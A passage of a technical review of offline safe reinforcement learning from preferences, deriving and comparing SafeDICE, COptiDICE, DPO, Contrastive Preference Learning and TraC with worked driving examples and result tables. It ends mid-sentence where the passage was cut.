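| Clear road ahead: overtake | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.3375 | 1.125 | 0.355 |
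| Oncoming traffic: overtake | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.1875 | 0.3125 | 0 |

The smallest ratio is 0.3125, so this is the estimated share. The last column shows the recovered distribution, which is the unlabelled column minus 0.3125 times the non-preferred column, all divided by 0.6875. Its total variation distance from the true preferred distribution (half the sum of the absolute differences) is 0.05.

The estimate is close because good drivers rarely do what bad drivers do most often. Let $\epsilon$ be the smallest value of $d^P/d^N$, which is $0.05/0.60 = 0.083$ in this example. Jang and colleagues state that the error is at most $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, or about 0.077 here.

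The proof contains a sign error, however. The factor $1-\hat\alpha$ equals $(1-\alpha)(1-\epsilon)$, but the proof uses $(1-\alpha)(1+\epsilon)$. With the correct sign, the error is $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ times the total variation distance between preferred and non-preferred behaviour. This error is never more than $\epsilon$, but it can exceed the published bound. For example, with only two pairs, preferred frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, and non-preferred frequencies of 0 and 1, the error is 0.1 and the published bound is 0.091. The difference is small and doesn't change the main conclusion that the error is close to zero if the bad drivers often do something that the good drivers almost never do.

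With exact distributions, the estimated share is $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\epsilon$, which is never below the true share, so the rule removes too much behaviour rather than too little. In the example, good drivers sometimes overtake with traffic approaching, presumably when it is far away, but the recovered distribution gives this zero probability. Removing too much is usually safer, but if bad drivers often have to brake hard and good drivers seldom do, the rule could also remove emergency braking.

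### From the recovered distribution to a policy

With millions of distinct states, no one can tabulate these frequencies. SafeDICE trains a discriminator, a network $c(s,a)$ that learns to tell the marked trajectories from the unlabelled ones, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^N}\left[\log c(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{d^U}\left[\log\big(1-c(s,a)\big)\right].$$

The best possible discriminator outputs $c = d^N/(d^U+d^N)$, so $1/c - 1$ equals $d^U/d^N$. For overtaking into oncoming traffic, it outputs $0.60/0.7875 = 0.762$, and $1/0.762 - 1$ gives the ratio of 0.3125. The estimate $\hat\alpha$ is the smallest value of $1/c - 1$ over the unlabelled data.

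The discriminator also supplies what Jang and colleagues call a preference-based reward,

$$r(s,a) = \log \frac{d^U(s,a) - \hat\alpha\, d^N(s,a)}{(1-\hat\alpha)\,d^U(s,a)} = \log \frac{1-(1+\hat\alpha)\,c(s,a)}{(1-\hat\alpha)\big(1-c(s,a)\big)}.$$

The log ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of the recovered frequency to the unlabelled frequency. In the example, it is 0.31 for waiting and 0.05 for overtaking on a clear road. For overtaking into oncoming traffic it would be minus infinity, so the implementation lowers $\hat\alpha$ by 0.00001, which makes the log ratio about −10.

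The next step is to find a stationary distribution $d$ with the smallest KL divergence from the recovered one. It must be one that some policy can produce. This is the Bellman flow constraint, which holds for every state $s$:

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{\bar s,\bar a} T(s \mid \bar s,\bar a)\, d(\bar s,\bar a).$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $T$ gives the transition probabilities. The constraint requires each state's frequency to equal the frequency of starting there or arriving from elsewhere. On the three-state road from the first section, the recorded drivers overtook with frequency 0.050, so the oncoming lane must have frequency $0.9 \times 0.050 = 0.045$. No policy could produce a distribution that kept the overtaking and set the oncoming lane's frequency to zero, although such a distribution would look safe.

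Now let $w = d/d^U$, the stationary-distribution ratio. The logarithm inside the KL divergence equals $\log w - r$, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average of $r - \log w$ under $d$. The constraint enters through a multiplier $\nu(s)$ for each state. After regrouping the terms and replacing the average under $d$ by a weighted average over the unlabelled data, the problem becomes

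$$\max_{w \ge 0} \min_{\nu}\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[\nu(s)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{d^U}\left[w(s,a)\big(A_\nu(s,a) - \log w(s,a)\big)\right],$$

$$A_\nu(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\nu(s')\right] - \nu(s).$$

Every average is now over starting states or recorded data. The multiplier $\nu$ acts as a value function, which estimates how good it is to be in a state, and $A_\nu$ estimates how much better or worse an action is than expected in that state.

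Because the problem is convex, the order of maximisation and minimisation can change. For a fixed $\nu$, setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $A_\nu - \log w - 1 = 0$, and therefore

$$w_\nu(s,a) = \exp\big(A_\nu(s,a) - 1\big).$$

With this value, $A_\nu - \log w$ equals 1 and only $w$ itself remains in the second average. What is left is a single minimisation:

$$\min_\nu\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[\nu(s)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{d^U}\left[\exp\big(A_\nu(s,a) - 1\big)\right].$$

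Finally, weighted behaviour cloning uses the ratio to train a policy by maximising $\mathbb{E}_{d^U}[w(s,a) \log \pi(a \mid s)]$. In the example, the weights are 1.36 for waiting, 1.05 for overtaking on a clear road and almost zero for overtaking into oncoming traffic.

SafeDICE estimates two ratios. The discriminator estimates the first, which compares the marked behaviour with the unlabelled data and becomes a reward. The second compares the safe policy with the unlabelled data and becomes the cloning weight. Although SafeDICE doesn't fit a reward to human comparisons, it still trains a separate function that scores every state and action, then optimises against it.

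SafeDICE's closed-form ratio removes the inner optimisation and leaves a single problem that is convex in $\nu$, so it would be misleading to call the method nested optimisation. Jang and colleagues use that term for two earlier methods, AlgaeDICE and ValueDICE, which have to solve a minimisation inside a maximisation. SafeDICE's problem is not convex in the weights of the neural network that represents $\nu$, but this is true of almost every method in the field. A fairer criticism is that SafeDICE is a chain of estimates, so errors in the discriminator affect $\hat\alpha$ and the reward, which affect $\nu$, the cloning weights and the policy.

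If the distributions were known exactly, the flow constraint would change nothing. Both $d^U$ and $d^N$ satisfy it, and so does the recovered distribution, because the constraint is linear and the subtraction keeps the total at 1. One could then clone with $\exp(r)$ as the weight, without training $\nu$. But performance fell on a walking task when Jang and colleagues removed the constraint, probably because a discriminator trained on finite data makes mistakes, and the constraint corrects some of them by requiring the weights to be consistent from one state to the next.

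### COptiDICE: the same ratio with known rewards and costs

SafeDICE adapts a derivation that already existed for data with recorded rewards and costs. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, start from the constrained MDP and write it in terms of the stationary distribution:

$$\max_{d \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_{d}\left[R(s,a)\right] - \beta\, D_f(d \,\|\, d^D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{d}\left[C(s,a)\right] \le \hat c,$$

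together with the Bellman flow constraint. $R$ and $C$ are the recorded reward and cost of a step, and $\hat c$ is the limit on the average cost. The term $D_f$ belongs to a family of divergences that includes the KL divergence, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it keeps the policy near the data. The same steps give

$$w(s,a) = \max\left(0,\ (f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{e(s,a)}{\beta}\right)\right), \qquad e(s,a) = R - \lambda C + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\nu(s')\right] - \nu(s),$$

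where $f$ is the function that defines the divergence and $\lambda$ is a price on cost, as in Safe RLHF. If $f(x) = x \log x$, $\beta = 1$, there is no cost and the reward is SafeDICE's $r$, this is exactly SafeDICE's formula.

COptiDICE also uses the ratio to estimate the new policy's cost, and this estimate determines how $\lambda$ changes. Lee and colleagues found that the plain version often exceeded the cost limit. They explain that errors matter more for cost than for reward. Ranking actions correctly may be enough to improve a policy, but meeting a cost limit depends on the actual cost.

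COptiDICE therefore constrains an upper bound on the cost. It reweights the recorded samples to make the estimated cost as high as possible while staying within a set distance of the original data and satisfying the flow constraint. A distance of zero gives the plain estimate, and a larger distance gives a more cautious policy. Lee and colleagues tested COptiDICE with the plain estimate and with the upper bound on 10,000 small random decision problems with a cost limit of 0.1. When the policy that collected the data had a cost of 0.11, the plain version and all the baselines clearly exceeded the limit. The upper-bound version generally met it but earned less reward when there were few recordings.

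Despite the upper bound, COptiDICE was unsafe on average in all three DSRL suites. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports that its average normalised costs were 1.78 in SafetyGymnasium, 1.47 in BulletSafetyGym and 1.58 in MetaDrive. In the same experiments, cloning every trajectory gave lower costs in BulletSafetyGym (1.35) and MetaDrive (1.41).

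### SafeDICE's results

Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on five simulated tasks. Three come from the Real-World RL suite (RWRL): swinging up a pole on a cart, making a two-legged robot walk, and making a four-legged robot walk. The other two, reaching a goal and pressing a button, come from Safety Gym and are like those in DSRL.

For each task they trained one agent to respect the safety constraint and another to ignore it. Both agents contributed to 2,000 unlabelled trajectories, or 5,000 in the cart task. The agent that ignored the constraint also supplied 10 to 80 labelled trajectories. In the three RWRL tasks the two agents earned almost the same reward, so they differed mainly in safety.

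Besides plain behaviour cloning, there were three baselines:

- PPL fits a Bradley-Terry reward that ranks every unlabelled trajectory above every marked one, then uses this reward as a cloning weight. The bad trajectories hidden in the unlabelled data therefore also count as good.
- DWBC takes its cloning weights from a discriminator and does not estimate a stationary distribution.
- DExperts, which comes from language modelling, contrasts a model of the unlabelled data with one of the marked data. In these tasks, Jang and colleagues replaced it with a loss that raises the probability of unlabelled actions and lowers that of marked ones.

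COptiDICE served as a reference with access to the true rewards and costs. The table gives average costs per trajectory, and its first column of numbers shows the cost of the safe agent's demonstrations.

| Task | Safe demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | PPL | DWBC | DExperts | SafeDICE | COptiDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 71.95 | 184.44 | 229.80 | 189.97 | 186.15 | 154.88 | 97.59 |
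| Two-legged walking | 56.14 | 152.25 | 128.46 | 105.63 | 173.20 | 68.90 | 77.86 |
| Four-legged walking | 97.01 | 178.10 | 169.93 | 167.15 | 178.75 | 148.21 | 130.21 |
| Reach goals | 13.80 | 51.47 | 52.31 | 47.96 | 50.82 | 39.49 | 48.79 |
| Press buttons | 12.09 | 98.18 | 99.97 | 96.31 | 97.30 | 70.67 | 111.10 |

SafeDICE had a lower cost than all four methods given the same information, and it also beat COptiDICE on three tasks. Jang and colleagues chose the best of eight settings for DWBC and DExperts, while SafeDICE's share came from its own rule. They also fixed the share by hand at values from 0 to 0.8 on the two-legged task, and none did better than the rule.

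SafeDICE's improvement over plain cloning ranges from 16 per cent on the cart task to 55 per cent on two-legged walking. Its results came close to the safe demonstrations only on the two-legged task, where no trajectory broke the constraint, compared with 22 per cent under plain cloning. On the button task, the cost was still almost six times that of the safe demonstrations, and normalised reward fell from 88.64 with plain cloning to 71.48. Some loss of reward was to be expected because the safe agent earned much less than the unsafe one on that task.

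Jang and colleagues also measured the average cost of the worst tenth of trajectories. On the cart task it was 404 for SafeDICE and 393 for plain cloning. They attribute these high costs to starting positions from which the cart cannot avoid a violation, but COptiDICE, trained on the same trajectories plus their costs, reduced the figure to 184. Most of the cost in SafeDICE's worst trajectories was therefore avoidable.

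In further tests on the two-legged task, SafeDICE kept its lead when the unlabelled data contained four times as many unsafe trajectories as safe ones. PPL did about as well with 50 marked trajectories, but SafeDICE's advantage grew as the number fell to 5. This is useful in practice, since marked accidents should be scarce.

### Estimating the ratios from thin data

The worked example assumed exact frequencies. In continuous spaces almost every state appears only once in the data, so SafeDICE has to rely on the discriminator's estimates. The rule for $\hat\alpha$ is especially fragile because it takes the minimum over these estimates, so a single error can change the share for the whole dataset.

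Suppose the discriminator is right about the three driving pairs but outputs 0.9 for some unusual harmless manoeuvre. The ratio there is $1/0.9 - 1 = 0.11$, so the estimated share drops from 0.3125 to 0.11. The weight for overtaking into oncoming traffic then rises from almost zero to 0.725, and the policy learns from most of the dangerous overtaking it should ignore. If the estimate falls to zero, every weight is 1 and SafeDICE becomes plain behaviour cloning. An overfitted discriminator can also make the estimate too high: if it memorises the marked trajectories and outputs less than 0.5 for every unlabelled pair, the estimated share exceeds 1, which is impossible.

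The cloning weights have a similar problem. Stationary-distribution ratios can become very large where data are scarce. SafeDICE's exact weights cannot exceed $1/(1-\hat\alpha)$, or 1.45 in the example, because the recovered distribution is formed only by removing behaviour from the unlabelled data. But the learned weights are exponentials of $A_\nu$ with no such limit, so an error of 3 in $A_\nu$ multiplies a weight by about 20, and a few recordings can dominate training.

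Jang and colleagues found the single minimisation numerically unstable, so their code replaces the second average with $\log \mathbb{E}_{d^U}[\exp(A_\nu)]$, which has the same solution but is more stable. The code also divides the cloning weights by their average.

Random outcomes add another bias, because the formula for $A_\nu$ averages over all possible next states but a recording shows only one of them. Suppose two equally likely outcomes would make $A_\nu - 1$ equal to 0 or 2. The correct weight is $e^1 = 2.7$, but averaging the weights of the separate outcomes gives $(1 + 7.4)/2 = 4.2$. Risky actions therefore get too much weight, which is a problem for a safety method. Lee and colleagues describe the same kind of bias in COptiDICE and note that it disappears when each action has only one possible outcome. Many simulated robot tasks meet this condition, but real traffic is less predictable.

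Kim and colleagues identify another problem with OptiDICE, the method without cost constraints that COptiDICE extends. OptiDICE's ratio can be zero for every action in a state that appears in the data, so the policy learns nothing from weighted cloning about what to do there. SafeDICE's exponential weights never reach zero, but a weight of 0.00005 has nearly the same effect. If most recordings of a car in the oncoming lane come from dangerous trips, SafeDICE also effectively discards most examples of how to return to the correct lane.

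Newer DICE methods avoid this by treating the value of the next state as a constant when they compute the gradient to train $\nu$, which makes training more stable on large problems. Kim and colleagues prove that this simplification changes the result to a policy ratio, which leaves out how often the new policy reaches each state. On the three-state road, this ratio would give a cost of 0.45 instead of 0.09.

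The error was also large in their experiments. On three simulated running tasks, predicting total reward from the policy ratio gave typical errors of 88 to 112. Training another function to recover the missing state frequencies reduced the errors to between 9 and 26. Their constrained method, CORSDICE, uses this correction and had average normalised costs of 0.71, 0.77 and 0.85 in the three DSRL suites. A stationary-distribution ratio can therefore give reliable cost estimates, but obtaining them required one more estimate.

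### More than two kinds of behaviour

In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) object to SafeDICE's assumption that unlabelled trajectories are either low-cost or high-cost. Many real drivers fall somewhere between very careful and reckless. The assumption held in Jang and colleagues' experiments because one safe agent and one unsafe agent had produced all the data.

The mixture formula still works with intermediate behaviour, but whatever remains after the subtraction counts as preferred, whether or not it is safe. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of trajectories with costs of 5, 50 and 200, with only those at 200 marked. Even if SafeDICE removes all the marked behaviour, the average cost of the rest is 27.5, which exceeds a limit of 20. SafeDICE cannot detect this because it has no cost limit, and the marked examples alone determine how strict it is.

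The marked examples also have to resemble the unmarked bad behaviour. If all of them show cars running red lights, subtracting them does not remove tailgating. Jang and colleagues tested a mild form of this problem in a small grid world, where two kinds of bad route appeared in different proportions in the marked and unlabelled data. SafeDICE avoided both kinds, but the marked examples included both.

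Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeDICE's published code on six DSRL tasks, using data with a range of costs. The unlabelled set contained every trajectory with more than half of the maximum reward, whatever its cost. The marked set contained 50 of these trajectories, chosen at random from those with costs in the top 30 per cent. On most tasks SafeDICE did about as well as plain behaviour cloning, and PPL did better than both, although PPL had done worse than SafeDICE on all five of the original tasks.

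This supports the objection, but the training settings had changed as well. Burnwal and colleagues used a learning rate 30 times smaller than the original and a penalty on the discriminator's gradients 100 times larger. SafeDICE depends heavily on its discriminator, so these settings may have caused some of the poor performance. Someone with only a fixed dataset could not easily tell the two explanations apart, because the data contain no costs for checking the resulting policy.

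## Contrastive Preference Learning and TraC: training the policy without a reward model

Direct methods avoid SafeDICE's chain of estimates by fitting the policy's action probabilities to the judgements, without a separate reward model. This works because, when reinforcement learning includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy, the best policy's action probabilities determine how good each action is. The idea became popular through language models and then spread to control tasks with long sequences of actions.

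### Direct Preference Optimization

The second stage of RLHF maximises a reward while a penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y$, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where the temperature $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rearranging the terms turns this objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, with

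$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The probability it gives each answer is the reference probability times the exponential of the answer's reward, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. Then $Z$ is 1.86 and the new probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27.

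With a real language model, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid it. They solved the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

In the small example, the policy ratios are 1.46 and 0.54, and their logarithms are 0.38 and −0.62. Adding $\log Z = 0.62$ to each logarithm gives back the rewards of 1 and 0.

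The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy $\pi_\theta$ and the reference policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

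Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) minimises this loss on a fixed set of comparisons. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger step when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. The update has a weight of 0.88 if the rejected answer scores 2 higher than the preferred one, and 0.12 if it scores 2 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

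DPO still fits a reward to the comparisons, but it computes that reward from the policy, as $\beta$ times the log policy ratio. This loses no generality, because every reward function can be written in this form, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. In experiments with language models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, at controlling sentiment, summarising text and single-turn dialogue. Unlike Safe RLHF, DPO doesn't need to generate new answers during training.

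### Segments with different starting points

A driving segment contains many actions, and each one affects the states that follow. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest value that any policy can reach from state $s$, counting the discounted rewards and the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards. Choosing an action is then the same problem as choosing an answer in DPO, with $Q^*$ in place of the reward and $V^*(s)$ in place of $\beta \log Z(x)$. The solution is $\pi^* = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{(Q^* - V^*)/\beta}$, and taking logarithms gives

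$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The optimal advantage $A^*$ measures how good an action is relative to the value of the state. The identity makes it equal to the temperature times the log policy ratio.

The two-stage methods apply the Bradley-Terry model to the summed rewards of two segments, and this identity does not remove every unknown from those sums. If each action has only one possible outcome, the reward of a step is $A^*(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_t) - \gamma V^*(s_{t+1})$. Over a segment of $k$ steps, the values in the middle cancel:

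$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) = \beta \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \gamma^t \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V^*(s_0) - \gamma^k V^*(s_k).$$

If two complete trips start from the same place, $V^*(s_0)$ cancels as $Z(x)$ does in DPO, and $V^*(s_k)$ is zero because the trip is over. Segments from driving logs can start and stop anywhere, so both values usually remain.

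Suppose two trips both reach their destinations, but one starts on a clear road with $V^* = 10$ and the other in heavy traffic with $V^* = 4$. Even if the drivers act equally well, the summed rewards differ by 6, and the Bradley-Terry model gives odds of about 400 to 1 in favour of the trip on the clear road. A loss that contained only policy ratios could fit this preference only by making the first driver's actions more likely. Correcting for the starting point would require training another model to estimate $V^*$. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) describe the same restriction in *SP3O*, writing that methods like DPO need predictable transitions and comparisons of full trajectories from the same state.

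### Regret instead of summed reward

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, removed the leftover values by changing the assumption about people. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) assumes that people judge a segment $\varsigma$ by its regret, which is how far its actions fell short of optimal ones:

$$\mathrm{regret}(\varsigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right] = -\sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

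Regret compares each action with what was possible in its own state, so an easy or difficult starting point does not count. The identity then turns the whole sum into log policy ratios. With the score

$$S_\theta(\varsigma) = \beta \sum_t \gamma^t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

the loss for a preferred segment $\varsigma^+$ and a rejected segment $\varsigma^-$ is

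$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPL}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(S_\theta(\varsigma^+) - S_\theta(\varsigma^-)\big)\right].$$

DPO is the special case where each segment has one action and both segments start from the same state. Hejna and colleagues' main version of CPL drops the reference policy and uses $\beta \log \pi_\theta$. They also tested the version above, which Gong and colleagues later adopted in PreSa.

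A single comparison shows how the loss works. The preferred segment has two actions with policy ratios of 1.5 and 1.2, and the other segment has ratios of 0.8 and 1.0. With $\beta = 1$ and no discount, the scores are

$$S(\varsigma^+) = \log(1.5 \times 1.2) = 0.59, \qquad S(\varsigma^-) = \log(0.8 \times 1.0) = -0.22.$$

The difference is 0.81, so the predicted preference probability is $\sigma(0.81) = 0.69$ and the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. Training lowers the loss by increasing the first two ratios relative to the other two. At a temperature of 0.1, the same ratios would give a probability of only 0.52. To reach 0.69, the product of the ratios on the preferred segment would have to be about 3,300 times the product on the other segment. A low temperature therefore lets the comparisons move the policy much further from the reference.

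The product of 1.8 means that, starting from the first state of the preferred segment, the new policy is 1.8 times as likely as the reference policy to produce that exact segment. The probability that the road and the other cars respond as they did is the same under both policies, so it cancels. CPL scores only this recorded segment, so it needs no stationary-distribution ratio.

CPL learns the policy directly, which avoids a constraint that is hard to enforce when actions are continuous. If a network were trained to predict the advantage and the policy derived from it, the advantages in each state would have to satisfy $\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{A^*(s,a)/\beta} = 1$. A policy satisfies this condition automatically because its probabilities add up to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL's policy is therefore always optimal for some reward function, and that with unlimited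 comparisons based on regret, it is optimal for the reward function underlying the judgements.

### What a finite set of comparisons leaves open

With limited data, many policies can have the same loss. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, where people compared only the first two and preferred each half the time. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of those two actions, and it is lowest when the ratio is 1. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 therefore has the lowest possible loss, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which usually takes the action that nobody judged.

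Adding a reference policy to the loss does not solve this. If the reference gives the three actions probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, both policies still have equal ratios on the two compared actions, so the loss is again the same. For a car, the third action could be a dangerous swerve. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2025) makes the related point that training on pairs gives no way to evaluate actions outside the data.

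CPL addresses this by multiplying the score of the rejected segment by a factor $b$ between 0 and 1. With $b = 0.5$ and a temperature of 1, the first policy in the example has a loss of 0.88 and the second has a loss of 1.43, so training now favours the first policy, which keeps to recorded actions. The factor also keeps some probability on the rejected actions, which are at least part of the data. However, familiar behaviour can be unsafe, and CPL has no cost limit to rule it out.

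### CPL's experiments

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. For each task, they trained a policy until it succeeded about half the time, recorded 2,500 episodes and cut segments of 64 steps from them. They assigned preferences by regret, which they calculated using value estimates from a separate agent that always succeeded. One kind of dataset had 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons. The other had 2,500 segments, all ranked against each other, which implies about 3.1 million comparisons.

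The main two-stage baseline, P-IQL, fits a reward model and then runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. When the policies received the robot's exact state, CPL did better than P-IQL on five of the six tasks with 10,000 comparisons, and it improved further with the full rankings. When they received camera images, the two methods were about equal on most tasks with 10,000 comparisons. With the full rankings, CPL did better on four tasks and tied on another. PPO did not consistently beat CPL, although it collected 3.84 million additional steps from the simulator.

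CPL also trained faster than P-IQL and used fewer parameters, because it trains only a policy, while P-IQL also needs a reward function and two value functions. For 200,000 steps of training from images on one graphics card, CPL took 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million for P-IQL.

These experiments favour CPL in one respect, because the artificial preferences follow the regret model exactly. P-IQL assumes that preferences depend on summed reward. Hejna and colleagues argue that this should not hurt it, because the optimal policy stays the same if P-IQL learns the advantages accurately and treats them as rewards. The published success rates are the best averages reached during training, and finding the best point to stop training requires trying the policies out.

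The results with real human judgements were mixed. The data came from simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 comparisons for the two datasets that include expert behaviour and 500 for the other two. The table gives normalised scores, including those of Preference Transformer, a two-stage method with a more elaborate reward model.

| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
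| Walker, with expert data | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay data | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, with expert data | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay data | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL did much better than both on one dataset and much worse on another. Because there were so few comparisons, it also needed an extra model to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer and label the rest of the data. Hejna and colleagues suggest that CPL did poorly on the walking dataset because a single person had labelled it using rules planned in advance, which may not match regret.

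Before CPL, Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) had already tried to skip the reward model in offline control. Their method, OPPO, introduced in *Beyond Reward*, trains an encoder to summarise each trajectory as a list of numbers and a policy to reproduce the trajectory from its summary. OPPO uses the preferences to find an ideal summary, close to those of preferred trajectories and far from the others, and the policy then acts on this summary. Kang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, including some with access to the true rewards. OPPO doesn't need the regret assumption, but its encoder and ideal summary do part of what a reward model would do.

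### Whether people judge regret

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed the regret model and illustrated it with two segments of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall, but the segment ends just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. If a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash −10, the summed rewards are 0 for the first segment and −1 for the second, so the usual model predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer the first. But the first segment has a regret of 10, because the driver turned a safe situation into a certain crash. The second has a regret of 0, because the scrape was the best possible outcome.

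This matters for safety because harm often happens after a segment ends. Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. Policies learned using regret also matched people's interests better. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the argument to language models, on the grounds that people judge unfinished reasoning by where it is likely to lead.

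The choice of model does not always matter. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that regret and summed reward give the same predictions when transitions are predictable and both segments start in the same state and end in terminal states. The leftover values cancelled above under these same conditions.

Assmus and colleagues object that people may not know the optimal policy, in which case they cannot judge how far a segment falls short of it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can judge this, which is less plausible when the labeller has little expertise. They also assume that people favour good decisions over lucky outcomes, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

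In Assmus and colleagues' alternative, people add up the rewards in the segment and then estimate how well the policy they are watching would do afterwards. This model also predicts that people will prefer the scrape to the imminent crash. The two models disagree when a segment starts badly. For example, a segment might start just after another car has swerved into the lane, and the driver might brake as well as possible but still collide, for a reward of −5. In a second segment, a driver carelessly scrapes a wall on an empty road, for a reward of −1. The regret model predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer the driver who braked well, and the alternative predicts 2 per cent.

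Knox and colleagues' main comparison was with summed reward, which ignores the future. Their results are good evidence that people look ahead, but weaker evidence that people allow for a bad starting state. If people don't, CPL will make emergency braking less likely because they dislike the collision. Assmus and colleagues' method would not help with a fixed dataset, because it collects new trajectories and judgements throughout training.

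### Sorting trajectories in TraC

TraC, the trajectory classification method of Gong and colleagues, adds a cost limit to this framework. It first sorts the recorded trajectories into desirable and undesirable ones. Every trajectory whose total cost exceeds the limit is undesirable. Among the safe ones, the top $x$ per cent by total reward are desirable and the bottom $y$ per cent are undesirable. TraC leaves out the rest.

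Each trajectory then receives a weight. For a desirable trajectory with total reward $R(\tau)$, it is

$$g(\tau) = \delta + (1-\delta)\,\frac{R(\tau) - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest totals in the dataset and $\delta$ is the smallest possible weight, 0.7 in the main experiments. Undesirable safe trajectories use the same formula in reverse, so that the lowest rewards have the highest weights. All unsafe trajectories have a weight of 1.

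If rewards range from 0 to 400 and the cost limit is 20, a desirable trajectory with a reward of 300 has a weight of 0.925, whether its cost is 0 or 19. Trajectories with costs of 21 and 200 are both undesirable, each with a weight of 1. The sorting therefore enforces the limit on each trajectory, which is stricter than limiting the average cost, but it ignores how far each trajectory's cost is above or below the limit.

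TraC trains only the reference policy and the final policy, and needs no reward model, cost model or value function. But sorting the trajectories requires the total reward and cost of each one. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, both totals came from the benchmark's records, with no human judgements. People could in principle sort the trajectories instead, but they would have to judge without recorded costs whether each one stayed within the cost limit.

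### The classification loss

Gong and colleagues point out that the obvious way to train on two sorted sets, raising the log-probability of desirable actions and lowering that of undesirable ones, is unstable because the logarithm has no lower bound. Reducing the probability of a bad action from 0.1 to 0.0001 improves the objective by 6.9, and reducing it from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-10}$ improves it by another 6.9, although the action is already too rare to matter. Training can keep improving the objective this way indefinitely while neglecting the good trajectories. SafeDICE's developers rejected an unbounded divergence for much the same reason.

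TraC instead trains the policy as a classifier. It uses CPL's score $S_\theta(\tau)$ and interprets $\sigma(S_\theta(\tau))$ as the probability that a trajectory is desirable. The loss is

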